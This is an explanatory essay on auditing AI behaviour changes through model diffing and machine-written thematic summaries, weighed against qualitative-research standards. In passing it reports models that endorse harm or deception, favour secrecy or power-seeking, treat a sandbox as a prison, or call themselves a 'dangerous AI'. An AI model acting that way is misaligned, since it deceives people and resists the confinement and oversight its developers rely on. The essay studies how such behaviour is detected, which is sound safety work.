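# Automated thematic summaries of changes in AI model behaviour: can they be trusted and reproduced?

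## What a thematic summary of a behaviour change claims

A thematic summary is a short list of recurring patterns, each with a name and a description, that an analyst draws from a large body of text. Social scientists have long written such summaries of interviews and open-ended survey answers. AI researchers now also use them to describe a behaviour change, which is a systematic difference between the outputs of two language models, or two versions of one model, on the same prompts. Such differences can appear when a developer retrains, edits or replaces a model. Another language model compares the two sets of outputs and condenses the differences into a few themes, which may go into a safety report or an alignment audit (an examination of whether a model behaves as its developers intend).

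Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, give an example. They took Llama 3 8B, an openly available model from Meta, and changed ten facts in it with Rank-One Model Editing, a technique that alters a model's weights directly so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. One edit made Tirana, the capital of Albania, the city where a man named Abel Seyler was living when he died. Ten changes of this size ought to leave everything else alone. The original and the edited model then responded to the same prompts: statements about personality and values, questions that invite common misconceptions, and the opening words of Wikipedia sentences. A language model reported three themes:

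- **Assessment reframing.** The edited model tends to turn a prompt into a test or questionnaire, with rating scales and diagnostic labels, where the original converses.
- **Topic drift.** The edited model often ignores the prompt and wanders off, notably into politics and human rights in Belarus, Albania and the USSR.
- **Ethical drift.** The edited model more often endorses maximising utility and dominance, and is more willing to justify harm or deception.

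An auditor would probably skip to the last of these. If ten edits to trivia made a model more willing to excuse deception, that would be a serious finding about a common way of updating models. But the sentence about ethical drift combines several claims, and some have better evidence than others.

### Why auditors use summaries at all

The usual alternative to a thematic summary is a fixed test. The Persona dataset, one of the prompt sets in this experiment, includes such a test. It covers 135 traits with 1,000 statements each, and the standard score is the probability that a model says "Yes" rather than "No" when asked whether it would make a statement. After the ten edits, that probability moved by about 0.015 on average, which suggests almost no change. Yet the edited model was bringing up Belarus in answers to unrelated questions, a behaviour that a fixed test is unlikely to cover because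 its designers would have to anticipate it.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that fixed evaluations detect only what their designers built them to measure. In model diffing, researchers instead compare two models without deciding beforehand what to measure. When Kempf and colleagues compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite this way, they found that the newer release used far more tables, a change Google had not documented. A direct count confirmed the increase, from 0.7% of answers to 13.9%. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) presents diffing as a search for "unknown unknowns", and as a first step that must be followed by rigorous validation.

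The other reason is volume. For each pairing of an edited model with a set of prompts, Pope and colleagues generated between 16,000 and 82,000 texts. At half a minute per text, one person would need about 130 to 680 hours to read them, so the texts have to be condensed. Here that took three steps, which leaves a reader of the summary far from the outputs. The texts became about 90 hypotheses, short statements of how the edited model's outputs differ from the original's. The hypotheses became a table of fifteen patterns, and the table became the three lines above.

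### Five claims inside one theme

Take "ethical drift" on its own. A reader will hear at least this much in it:

1. The two models' answers really do differ in this respect.
2. The edited model is the one that endorses harm more.
3. It does so often enough to matter.
4. What changed is the model's ethics, and not something that merely looks like ethics.
5. No equally important change is missing from the list.

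To check that the difference exists, someone can use the description alone to guess which model wrote an answer. Pope and colleagues tested their hypotheses this way, with a language model as the judge and held-out outputs that had not been used to write the hypotheses. They report an AUC, the probability that the judge scores a random output of one model above a random output of the other, where 0.5 is chance. They did not test the themes this way; they call the summarising step "purely descriptive" and leave statistical testing of themes to future work.

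The support for ethical drift therefore has to come from the hypotheses underneath it, and that support is weak. One hypothesis, that the edited model is more eager to spend every resource on world-shaping goals, scored 0.595. Another, that it treats a sandbox (a closed test environment) as a prison, scored 0.584. A judge given either description would rank a pair of outputs correctly about 59 times in 100. On prompts from other categories, the sandbox hypothesis scored 0.492, which is no better than chance. There is probably a slight difference between the models, but in the sandbox case it seems to reflect behaviour on one kind of prompt more than behaviour in general.

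The direction of a change can easily get lost. Some of the hypotheses about misconceptions were unclear about which model made which errors, or had the models the wrong way round. The judge could still use such a description to tell the models apart, but with their labels swapped. This caused no problem at that stage, because the test that Pope and colleagues used rejects reversed hypotheses. However, nobody repeated the check after the summariser (the language model that writes the themes) had reworded everything. The old yes/no scores for the two categories just mentioned fell by 0.006 and 0.011 after the edits. Those changes are too small to prove anything, but a reader who saw the words "ethical drift" would have expected the scores to rise.

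The three themes describe frequency only with phrases like "tends to", "often" and "more often". Qualitative researchers are familiar with this habit. In *Using thematic analysis in psychology*, a 2006 guide that became the standard reference, the psychologists Braun and Clarke say that wording such as "many participants" serves to persuade readers that a theme really existed in the data, and they ask whether it tells readers much.

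Kempf and colleagues report a hypothesis that was always right about direction but rarely applied. They examined a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that this model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice picked out the right model every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of the held-out prompts, or about 17 out of 500. Reporting only "gives harmful advice" makes a rare behaviour sound habitual, while reporting only the 3.4% might make a reliable finding look like noise. Combining the two numbers into one score hides the difference between rare and common behaviours. If the score is the share of prompts on which the judge picks the right model minus the share on which it picks the wrong one, this hypothesis gets 0.034, the same as a hypothesis that applies to every prompt and picks the right model 51.7% of the time. Measuring how common a behaviour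 is requires counting it across all the outputs and keeping that count separate from the score for direction.

The number of hypotheses supporting a pattern doesn't measure the share of answers that show it, because each hypothesis comes from a whole group of prompts and may hold for many or few of the answers in that group. The number is only a rough sign of which pattern is wider. In the fifteen-row table that Pope and colleagues publish, the two rows behind ethical drift together cite 14 hypotheses and the row on questionnaire formats cites 40, so the questionnaire pattern may be wider.

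The table reveals more than the summary about what the ethical drift theme means. Five of the 14 hypotheses that support it also support the questionnaire row. Pope and colleagues warn that a hypothesis can pass their test without being accurate in every clause, since the judge needs only enough clues to tell the models apart. A hypothesis that mentions both quizzes and excuses for deception could pass on the quizzes alone. An edited model could also print a survey item in favour of lying, with "agree" marked beside it, and a summariser could file this under ethics. Whether that happened here is unknown, and testing how well a judge can tell the models apart would not settle it. Someone would have to read the answers with a clear definition of "endorse" and consider whether the model was only printing a survey item.

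The claim that nothing important is missing is the hardest to check, because testing the listed themes can't show what they leave out. The table reveals some of the omissions. One row reports more proselytising, more doctrinal judgement and even offensive content from the edited model, and another reports that it sometimes says it is human or a "dangerous AI". The three themes mention neither, though an auditor might well care more about both than about rating scales. The table also has omissions. One hypothesis that passed the test describes the edited model as readier to treat deception and broken promises as ways to do good, but no row cites it, not even the row on harm and deception.

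Other changes are missing from the summary entirely. Kempf and colleagues tried two diffing methods on a model fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that its user is a woman. Both methods correctly reported that the model's answers had become shorter and poorer, but both missed the assumption. Kempf and colleagues noticed the omission only because they already knew what the model had been fine-tuned to do.

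### Codes, themes, codebooks and coders

Thematic summaries use terms from qualitative research. A code is a label attached to a piece of text to mark what it shows, and the person or language model that attaches it is a coder. Suppose an edited model produces four answers. A coder might label the first "rating scale" because it asks the user to rate their agreement from 1 to 5, the second "diagnostic label" because it tells the user that they show signs of social anxiety, the third "answer key" because it supplies one, and the fourth "off-topic politics" because it turns to Albanian dissidents. A theme is a broader pattern built from several codes. An analyst who notices that the first three codes belong together can write the theme "the edited model treats conversation as assessment".

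Whoever takes that last step has to make choices. For Braun and Clarke, a theme captures something important in relation to the research question, and no frequency threshold determines what counts as one. They find it absurd that a pattern in 50% of the texts should count as a theme and one in 47% should not. In Clarke's study of 26 talk shows, the key themes appeared in anywhere from 2 to 22 shows. Braun and Clarke also object to saying that themes "emerged" from the data, because this hides the analyst's role in choosing them. The objection applies with some force to a machine-written list, which looks as if nobody chose the themes.

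A codebook is the written list of codes with the rules for applying them. *Attempting rigour and replicability in thematic analysis of qualitative research data*, a case study of how one team built its codebook, gives each entry a label, a definition, a description, any qualifications or exclusions, and examples from the raw data. The exclusions tend to matter most. If the entry for "rating scale" has no rule for cases where the user asked for a questionnaire, two careful coders will count different answers. When the coder is a language model, more than the codebook must be held constant. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) defines such a coder as a specific model version together with its prompt and its sampling settings (which control how random its output is), so changing any of these creates a different coder.

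Braun and Clarke divide thematic analysis into six phases. The analyst reads the whole data set, ideally at least once before coding anything, then codes all of it and sorts the codes into candidate themes. The analyst then reviews the themes in two passes, first rereading every extract under each theme to check that they form a coherent pattern, then rereading the entire data set to check that the themes fit it. After this review, the analyst defines and names the themes and writes them up, with extracts as evidence. In practice, analysts move back and forth between the phases, and schools of thematic analysis disagree about how much of the process a codebook should govern.

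In the knowledge-editing case, the summariser received the validated hypotheses but not the answers, so it could not carry out either pass of the review. It did list the hypotheses behind each pattern, which at least lets a human go back and reread the answers.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently repeated or independent analyses give the same result. Validity is how accurately a theme describes the models' behaviour. A theme can be completely reliable without being valid.

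Pope and colleagues cut most answers off at 112 tokens, perhaps 80 words, to save memory and money. In a hypothetical case with the same cutoff, an edited model has one new habit. It sets out the case for a statement before rejecting it, usually in the second paragraph, which the cutoff removes. An auditor runs the comparison ten times, with three different summarisers and fresh prompts each time, and gets "more willing to justify deception" on every run. Human coders who read the same clipped answers agree. The theme is reliable but false, and more runs would not correct it because they would cut off the rejection too.

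Something similar happens with real data. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and judged how attracted the daters were. The researchers knew independently whether each pair had exchanged contact details. ChatGPT's ratings correlated with the humans' at between 0.21 and 0.35, but neither correlated with the exchange of contact details at more than about 0.12. Both ChatGPT and the humans had read negative wording as a sign of rejection, although it weakly predicted attraction in these conversations. Pita concludes that "agreement is reliability, not validity". The experiment is a single study and concerns prediction rather than coding, but it shows how a shared mistake produces agreement.

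*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures the same gap in judge models, the language models that score or compare outputs. It tests how steady a judge's verdict stays when only surface features of a text change, and how readily the verdict moves when the quality being judged changes. Judges that met a high threshold for steadiness scored 0.945 on it but only 0.319 on responsiveness. They usually detected when a claim had been broadened, but usually missed when it had become more committed. This is a problem for anyone who wants a judge to distinguish "sometimes entertains deception" from "endorses deception".

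The checks on a summary have a natural order. An auditor first needs to know how the themes were produced, since each step of condensing can introduce errors, and then has to choose a standard of quality, because the schools of qualitative research do not share one. Next, the auditor measures agreement between coders and checks whether the coders who agree are right. The auditor then checks each theme against the models' outputs for its existence, direction, frequency and meaning. Repeating the whole analysis shows whether the same themes appear again. The search for what is missing comes late because it requires knowing which prompts and outputs the analysis covered, and disclosure comes last, once there are results to report.

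## How the summaries are produced

Methods for summarising a behaviour change all collect outputs from two models, have a language model describe the differences, and then shorten the list of descriptions. They differ mainly in who chooses the prompts and how much they test the descriptions before shortening the list. Pope and colleagues applied a pipeline to the edited Llama model that tests its hypotheses more strictly than the alternatives, so it is a useful case for examining how much of a summary the testing covers.

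### Writing the hypotheses

The pipeline first sorts prompts into groups on similar subjects, called contexts, because a difference that appears across a whole group is less likely to be a quirk of one prompt. The Persona statements already come in 135 categories, each of which serves as a context. The other two prompt sets are TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions invite common misconceptions, and BOLD, which contains 23,679 openings of Wikipedia sentences. For these, an embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and a clustering algorithm groups prompts with similar numbers. This gives 15 contexts for TruthfulQA and 50 for BOLD.

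Both models then answer the same prompts under the same sampling settings. Within each context, the pipeline sets some prompts aside for testing. It splits the data by prompt because two answers to the same prompt can be so similar that a hypothesis based on one would too easily pass a test on the other.

GPT-5 reads 20 outputs from each model and writes one hypothesis of at most 100 words. It is instructed to focus more on differences in content and meaning than on style or formatting. After the first ten hypotheses, a language model summarises what the earlier ones covered, and GPT-5 is also instructed to look for something else. Pope and colleagues added this instruction to broaden coverage. In one comparison, slightly fewer hypotheses passed the test with it (117 of 135) than without it (124), though the 124 overlapped slightly more in their wording.

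The instruction also distorts any count of hypotheses. Once the early hypotheses cover a widespread habit, the instruction steers later ones toward other behaviours, so the habit may get fewer hypotheses than its frequency warrants.

### Testing the hypotheses

Each hypothesis then goes to a cheaper judge model, Qwen3-Next. The judge receives the hypothesis and one held-out output with its prompt, but not the name of the model that wrote the output. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the output fits the description of model 1. In the editing study, it scored 200 outputs per hypothesis, half from each model.

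A Mann-Whitney test then uses these scores to assess the hypothesis. It compares each output from model 1 with each output from model 2, which gives 10,000 pairs if there are 100 outputs from each model. The AUC is the share of pairs in which model 1's output scores higher, with ties counting half. The p-value is the probability that a useless hypothesis would reach an AUC at least as high by chance. Only the order of the scores matters, so a judge can score every output between 40 and 60 without harming the test, as long as it ranks them well.

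With 200 outputs, chance typically moves the AUC by about 0.04. For the hypothesis about spending every resource on world-shaping goals, the AUC of 0.595 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01. That would be fair evidence if it were the only hypothesis tested, but the Persona prompts produced 135 hypotheses, and about seven of them would pass the usual 5% threshold even if the two models were identical.

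The Benjamini-Hochberg correction deals with this problem. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each rank its own threshold, 5% multiplied by the rank and divided by the number of tests. It then finds the last p-value in the ranking that is below its threshold, and accepts that hypothesis and every one ranked before it. For 135 tests, the threshold is about 0.0004 at rank 1 and 0.015 at rank 41. A p-value of 0.01 would therefore fail if few other p-values were small, but it would pass if at least 27 others were as small. On average, no more than 5% of the accepted hypotheses should be flukes. That is about two out of 41, and the procedure can't identify which ones.

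Writing and testing a hypothesis costs about nine cents, so a full set of 200 costs about $18, not including the cost of generating the outputs.

### The results for distillation and editing

Pope and colleagues also tried the pipeline on reasoning distillation. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on a large collection of step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 model. The table shows averages over three runs of each study.

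| Prompt set | Hypotheses written | Passed, distillation | Mean AUC | Passed, editing | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 135 | 108 | 0.740 | 41 | 0.626 |
| BOLD | 50 | 25.3 | 0.703 | 37.3 | 0.709 |
| TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.707 | 12.7 | 0.705 |

The AUCs are averages for the hypotheses that passed. (The paper's running text attributes the 25 to TruthfulQA, which can't be right, since that set produced only 15 hypotheses.)

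Distillation changed the answers to Persona prompts far more than editing did, but on BOLD, more hypotheses passed for editing. One possible reason is that the edit altered facts about named people. Another is that the editing study used 200 judgments per hypothesis and the distillation study used 120, and weaker differences can pass when there are more judgments.

The summary for distillation, like the one for editing, has three themes. The distilled model analyses the prompt and stays on the subject, while the original drifts into tangents. It describes itself as an AI without goals of its own and favours human supervision, while the original adopts personas and considers secrecy or seeking power. It also rejects harm and deception more consistently. Pope and colleagues suggest that the effects of R1's training on human feedback may have carried over to the smaller model along with the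 reasoning.

Part of this may be due to the original model's incoherence. According to the hypotheses, it contradicts itself, repeats the prompt and breaks into unrelated anecdotes. When it endorses secrecy, that might be just one of several conflicting answers and weak evidence of any stable tendency. The choice of prompts also affects the summary. Every hypothesis cited for secrecy, harm or deception came from the Persona set, which contains direct questions about these subjects. An auditor who had used only BOLD would probably have written a summary about accuracy and staying on topic.

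Free-form answers revealed a change that the fixed Persona test missed. On statements about narcissism, the probability of a "Yes" rose by only 0.04 after distillation, but a hypothesis about the free-form answers reached an AUC of 0.90. The distilled model analysed the statements step by step, whereas the original had given blunt endorsements, rejections and flattery.

### Where the statistics stop

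GPT-5 is also the summariser. It receives the validated hypotheses from all three prompt sets but not their AUCs, so a hypothesis that barely passed looks the same as one that separated the models easily. It produced a table of 19 patterns for distillation and the table of 15 described earlier for editing. The published instructions end with the table, and the paper doesn't explain how 19 or 15 patterns became three themes.

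Pope and colleagues did not test the themes, so the 5% limit on flukes applies to the hypotheses but not to anything written afterwards. A reader who sees "statistically validated" near the top of such a report could easily assume that the themes were validated too.

Figures in the appendix suggest how much rewording can lower a hypothesis's score. Pope and colleagues shortened 12 validated hypotheses from these two studies by hand for printing, and had the judge test the short versions. Nine scored lower than the originals. The one about narcissism fell from 0.900 to 0.746, which is still strong. The one about spending every resource fell from 0.595 to 0.562. If that test also used 200 outputs, its p-value rises from about 0.01 to about 0.065, which would fail even without a correction for multiple tests. A theme that merges a dozen hypotheses departs much further from the validated wording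 than these careful summaries of single hypotheses.

Merging also removes information about when a behaviour appears. The editing summary presents topic drift and ethical drift as general traits of the edited model. In the table behind it, 26 of the 30 hypotheses cited for political detours come from BOLD and TruthfulQA, while 13 of the 14 cited for ethical drift come from Persona. So the model seems to drift off topic mainly on prompts about facts and people, and to sound ruthless mainly on prompts about its values. An auditor would want to know this because the two problems would affect different users.

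Pope and colleagues also condensed the same hypotheses without a summariser. They grouped hypotheses that led the judge to give similar scores to the same outputs, then chose a representative of each group, favouring those with high AUCs. The three representatives they print for the edited model are that it turns entertainers into political figures, that it pivots from unrelated topics to human rights in Eastern Europe, and that it replaces a personal tone with a clinical one. None of them mentions ethics, which is unsurprising because the method favours strong hypotheses and the ethical ones were weak. Still, an auditor who read this list would have formed quite a different impression of the edited model from one who read the three themes.

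### Clustering the differences

Earlier methods relied less on formal testing. Report Cards (Yang and colleagues, 2024) produces qualitative descriptions of a model's behaviour for people to read alongside its numerical scores. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to describe how the outputs of two models differ, and calls these differences "vibes".

In VibeCheck, GPT-4o reads both models' answers to five prompts at a time and proposes scales on which the answers differ, such as formal to friendly. A summarising step keeps the most common scales. Two judge models then compare the answers to each prompt in a separate validation set, giving 1 if the first model's answer is higher on the scale, −1 if it is lower and 0 if there is no difference. VibeCheck drops a scale if the judges barely agree or if the average score is below 0.05. It then looks for more differences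 in the answers that the remaining scales don't distinguish. Dunlap and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B was friendlier and funnier than GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, used more formatting, and commented less on ethics. Ten scales together identified the right model about 80% of the time.

Pope and colleagues object that the outputs of Report Cards and VibeCheck lack rigorous statistical validation. This objection is a little overstated for VibeCheck, which checks its scales on separate data. However, it uses fixed cut-offs and does not correct for the number of scales it tries.

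The bigger problem for an auditor is that VibeCheck favours common differences, first by keeping the most frequent scales and then by averaging over all prompts. The rare but reliable finding about the model fine-tuned on risky financial advice would average only 0.034, so VibeCheck would discard it for falling below the cut-off. GPT-4o can also overlook differences that can only be found by fact-checking the answers. In one trial, Dunlap and colleagues compared VibeCheck's findings with those of 200 people who had read answers by GPT-3.5 and by humans. VibeCheck found most of the differences that the people had noticed, but it missed that GPT-3.5 makes up facts.

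Kempf and colleagues rebuilt the approach for 1,000 prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. It runs in four steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between the two answers to each prompt.
2. The pipeline replaces the names "Model A" and "Model B" with a neutral placeholder and clusters the descriptions by meaning, so that "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" end up together.
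3. Gemini writes one testable hypothesis for each cluster.
4. The pipeline restores the names and counts them. If at least 65% of the descriptions in a cluster name the same model, the hypothesis attributes the behaviour to that model. Otherwise the pipeline discards the cluster.

The 65% rule removes noise, but it could also remove a real change. Suppose a new model writes longer answers to coding questions and shorter answers to personal ones. The descriptions would form one cluster about length, the names would split evenly between the two models, and the rule would discard the cluster. The clustering algorithm also leaves isolated descriptions unclustered, so a difference that appears on only one or two prompts will rarely become a hypothesis, even if it is serious.

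### Counting features with a sparse autoencoder

Another method counts features of the text before any language model describes the differences. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that researchers train on the internal workings of a language model. When a language model reads a token (a word or part of a word), it represents the token as a long list of numbers, and a single number usually has no clear meaning. The autoencoder converts this list into a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero, and from which it must be able to rebuild the original. Because it can use only a few entries at a time, each entry, called a feature, tends to correspond to something recognisable, such as mentions of dogs.

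Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used features to compare the outputs of different models. They fed the outputs to a separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, whose autoencoder has 65,536 features, so they needed no access to the internals of the models they were comparing. For each feature, they calculated the share of outputs in which it appeared, subtracted one model's share from the other's, and kept the 200 features with the largest differences. A language model labelled these features from examples of text that did and didn't activate them. The researchers then gave it the labels, asked "What are the most significant, interesting differences?" and got back at most ten hypotheses. When they compared xAI's Grok 4 with nine other models, the top hypothesis was that Grok 4 more often clarifies ambiguities in a question. The difference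 was 20 percentage points, as measured by a judge model.

The counting covers every output. Jiang and colleagues estimate that having a language model read everything instead would cost two to eight times as much. Judgement enters later, when a language model names the features and selects which differences are interesting.

The list of features also limits what the method can find. The autoencoder came from the company Goodfire, and Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521 of its features. They suggest in a footnote that this may be because Goodfire removed "a significant portion of harmful features". That is a problem for auditors, who are looking above all for harmful behaviour, though it may be a sensible precaution in a public release.

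Kempf and colleagues compared the autoencoder method with their own clustering method. They changed the autoencoder method so that the reader model received the prompt as well as the answer, because the meaning of "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the question was about helping a friend or hurting one. Overall, the two methods were about equally good at predicting which model would show a behaviour, but they described behaviour at different levels. The clustering method reported that the newer Gemini model uses tables to organise information, while the autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. For the model trained on risky financial advice, one autoencoder hypothesis said that it uses more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences that encourage harmful actions, a description an auditor might well skip over. Only the clustering method detected that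 this model's average answer length had fallen from 496 tokens to 68. The autoencoder method was more explicit about Gemini's increased use of mathematical notation, which a direct count confirmed.

People often also edit the final list. In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) used an autoencoder to find the kinds of words in existing texts that one model predicts better than another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled the groups, but Tjuatja and Neubig rewrote inaccurate labels by hand, threw out groups that made no sense, and sorted the rest into broader categories using clustering, a language model and their own exploration of the data.

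*In your own words* (Wang, Saperstein and Pierson, 2026) applies a similar method to survey answers about race, gender and sexual orientation. The researchers chose 32 themes for each subject, partly because 64 produced many duplicates. They then removed a few that were unclear or concerned only writing style, which left 26 for race. These decisions are reasonable, and both papers disclose them, but a reader who sees only the final list could easily mistake the number of themes for a fact about the data.

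### Agents that write their own prompts

All these methods need prompts chosen in advance, and they can miss a behaviour that those prompts rarely trigger. In 2026, Google DeepMind tried to address this with "diffing agents", language models that write new prompts as they search for differences. Each agent receives a starting prompt, such as a request for a haiku about a rainy Monday. It then has ten turns to question both models and can request up to five answers from each at a time. Its instructions are to assume that the models are identical, to look for prompts that would contradict its hypothesis about a difference, and to report no difference if that hypothesis fails.

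The agent must also state when a behaviour occurs, information that the three themes about the edited Llama model had lost. One agent reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro often adds suicide helplines when it refuses a request about weapons or severe violence, while Gemini 3 Pro offers them only when the prompt mentions self-harm, a difference that a developer could act on. The stated conditions deserve some caution, though, because in tests with planted changes the agents were better at finding a behaviour than at identifying its trigger.

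The small samples are a weakness. If one model shows a behaviour in all five answers to a prompt and the other in none, chance would produce that split only about once in 250 times. For a split of four to one, chance would produce a result at least as lopsided about 10% of the time, which is above the 5% level mentioned in the agent's instructions. An agent can gather more evidence with further prompts, but it will find all-or-nothing differences much more easily than moderate ones. A few dozen answers also can't support the absolute wording in the published findings, such as "strictly avoids", "exclusively" and "every single time".

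The same agent proposes a hypothesis, tests it and decides when to stop, with no separate judge and no held-out data. Google DeepMind expects that using different agents to propose and test hypotheses would substantially reduce false findings.

In the last step, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the three "most interesting" of the nearly 50 findings that 50 runs had produced for each pair of models. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, it chose the change in helplines, a difference in emoji use, and a preference for one method of computing Fibonacci numbers over another. A safety auditor would probably not rank the Fibonacci finding in the top three, though it might interest a programmer. Since the post prints only the selected findings, an auditor can't tell whether Gemini left out something more serious.

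## Choosing between coding reliability, codebook and reflexive analysis

An auditor has to decide what makes a language model's list of themes good. Qualitative researchers disagree about this, partly because they disagree about what a theme is. In *Reflecting on reflexive thematic analysis* (2019), Braun and Clarke distinguish three families of thematic analysis with different assumptions about knowledge. The table is based on their fuller description in *One size fits all?* (2021).

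| | Coding reliability | Codebook | Reflexive |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a theme is | Usually a topic | Often a topic | A shared meaning with a central idea |
| Who makes it, and when | The researchers, before most of the coding | A team, early on, with later revisions | An interpreter, out of the codes |
| What the codebook does | Fixes what coders look for | Organises and records the analysis | There is no codebook |
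| What counts as good work | Independent coders agree | The framework suits the purpose and gives usable findings | The reading is coherent and well supported, and the analyst has examined their own assumptions |

The difference between a topic and a shared meaning matters a good deal in an audit. A topic covers everything people said about a subject. Braun and Clarke criticise a study of people with multiple sclerosis for reporting two topics as themes: what helped patients talk about stress with a doctor and what got in the way. They prefer a theme from a study of attitudes to weight loss, "weight-loss activity as good for every woman", because readers can see from its name alone what the participants' stories had in common.

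Of the three themes reported for the edited Llama model, "assessment reframing" has a central idea, that the model treats a conversation as a test. "Ethical drift" is closer to a topic, because it groups dominance, utility maximisation and excuses for deception, which may have little in common except that they all concern ethics.

Coding reliability is the oldest of the three approaches. VibeCheck resembles it in dropping any scale on which its two judge models barely agree. Codebook methods are more pragmatic. Researchers at Britain's National Centre for Social Research developed one of them, framework analysis, in the 1980s for studies of social policy. It let several people code different parts of the data and answer set questions by a deadline, much as many auditors need to do.

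Reflexive analysis is Braun and Clarke's own approach, and one person can do all of it. They cite, as an example, research by Ho and colleagues on foreign domestic helpers in Hong Kong. Ho wondered what lay behind the participants' words, reflected on his own experience of hiring helpers, and looked for passages that resembled or contradicted what he had noticed. A coding reliability analyst would see Ho's experience as an employer as a source of bias, while a reflexive analyst would see it as a resource, provided that Ho questions it.

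### Why reflexive analysts reject agreement scores

Concluding that a label is right because two coders independently chose it assumes that the passage had a right label before anyone read it. Reflexive analysts don't accept this. They think an analyst makes a theme out of the data, theoretical assumptions and skill, so a second analyst with other assumptions could make a different theme without either being mistaken. In a 2023 passage that Glessmer (2026) quotes, Braun and Clarke write that reflexive approaches reject "the notion that coding can ever be accurate".

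Braun and Clarke, following the psychologist Lucy Yardley, argue that agreement between two coders shows only that they were trained to code alike. Janice Morse, another critic, adds that codes have to be coarse and superficial before people will agree on them. Braun and Clarke therefore call reliability checks "illogical, incoherent and ultimately meaningless" in reflexive analysis. They are happy for a second researcher to join the analysis to enrich the reading, but not to confirm it.

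The argument is stronger for some labels than for others. Two coders who disagree about whether an answer contains a rating scale can look again, because this is a matter of fact, but judging whether an answer is grudging depends much more on the reader.

Defenders of agreement checks have two replies, neither of which requires a single correct reading. Richard Boyatzis, whose 1998 book is a standard text for coding reliability, wanted to "bridge the divide" between interpretive and quantitative research by giving quantitative researchers evidence of a kind they recognise. O'Connor and Joffe (2020), in *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research*, add that comparing codes makes a team more systematic, makes its process easier to inspect, and starts discussions about why its members read a passage differently.

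I find the practical defence persuasive for codes, but it supports the comparison more than the score.

The benefits come from people discussing their disagreements, which two language models that score outputs separately don't do. An auditor who uses the models as coders gets these benefits only by reading the cases where they differ.

### How to judge an interpretive theme

Reflexive analysts have their own standards. Braun and Clarke ended their 2006 guide with 15 criteria, and in 2021 they added 20 questions for reviewers and editors. Much of this guidance covers recording decisions, developing coherent themes and describing the analyst's position.

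The record should describe what the analysts did, since readers learn very little from a generic description of the method. For a machine-written summary, it would show which hypotheses went into each theme, which findings were left out, and why.

A coherent theme has one central idea and clear limits. Braun and Clarke suggest checking whether the analyst can describe its scope and content in a couple of sentences. The extracts must support the analyst's claims, and the analyst should consider other obvious ways to read them. Real patterns nearly always have exceptions, so Braun and Clarke are suspicious of an analysis that presents a pattern as having none.

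In an audit, the analyst's account of their position would include who employs them, what they expected to find, whether they read the outputs or only a list of hypotheses, and anything else that might have shaped their reading. Someone who has spent a year studying deceptive models will probably read an ambiguous answer differently from someone who builds customer service bots.

Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis*, turned Braun and Clarke's criteria into scoring rubrics. They used language models to analyse 15 interviews about the well-being of software engineers. Three experts then scored the resulting themes from 1 to 4 on eight criteria:

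- a central organising concept
- relevance to the research question
- clear boundaries
- supporting data
- a good definition
- an informative name
- a contribution to the overall analysis
- distinct subthemes, if there are any

Scoring a theme separately on each criterion shows what is wrong with it. The theme "Supportive Organizational Infrastructure and Leadership" had plenty of supporting data (median score 3) but lacked a clear central concept (median 1) and clear boundaries (median 1). The experts suggested merging it into another theme. They scored nine themes, all from the most promising of five combinations of models, so the scores don't represent typical output.

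Four experts also compared codes written by people and by language models, without knowing which were which. They preferred the models' codes in 58 of 95 judgments (61%). Much of this apparent preference came from one expert, who chose the models' codes 20 times out of 23, while the other three together split 38 to 34.

When the experts scored the models' codes on a separate rubric, the lowest average, 2.59 out of 4, was for balancing surface meaning with underlying meaning. Martinez Montes and colleagues take this as a sign that language models struggle with interpretation. That may be true, but their prompt told the models to code at the "semantic" (surface) level, so the models may have lost some marks for following instructions. The models also date from the first half of 2025 or earlier.

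The highest average, 3.21, was for explaining why a passage mattered. The experts warned that a strong explanation could make a weak code look better than it was. This is a serious problem for anyone who judges themes by coherence, because a language model can write a fluent justification for a bad theme as easily as for a good one. An auditor has to check the outputs for cases that the explanation doesn't fit.

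### The dispute over generative AI

In December 2025, 419 qualitative researchers from 32 countries signed an open letter against using generative AI in reflexive analysis. *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025) argues that such analysis requires "a subjective, positioned, and reflexive researcher". Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)*, lists their three reasons: generative AI can't make meaning, people should do qualitative research, and the technology harms the environment and the workers who filter toxic content. Jowsey and colleagues accept that the last reason is more ethical than methodological, but see all three as connected.

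Their main argument is about what reflexive analysis is. If it consists of a person examining how their own position shapes what they see, a system without such a position can't do it, however good its themes look, and improving the model would not resolve the objection.

Several replies appeared in the same journal in 2026. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues, in *Beyond Binary Positions*, warn that rejecting generative AI entirely could cut qualitative research off from developments elsewhere and rests on a misunderstanding of current practice. Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer, in *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, object to treating generative AI as one method, since researchers can configure many open models for their own purposes. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the signatories' concerns about meaning, bias and the environment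 but doesn't think they justify a ban. Greenhalgh would rather ask who has authority over the interpretation, and distinguishes AI-led from human-led analysis.

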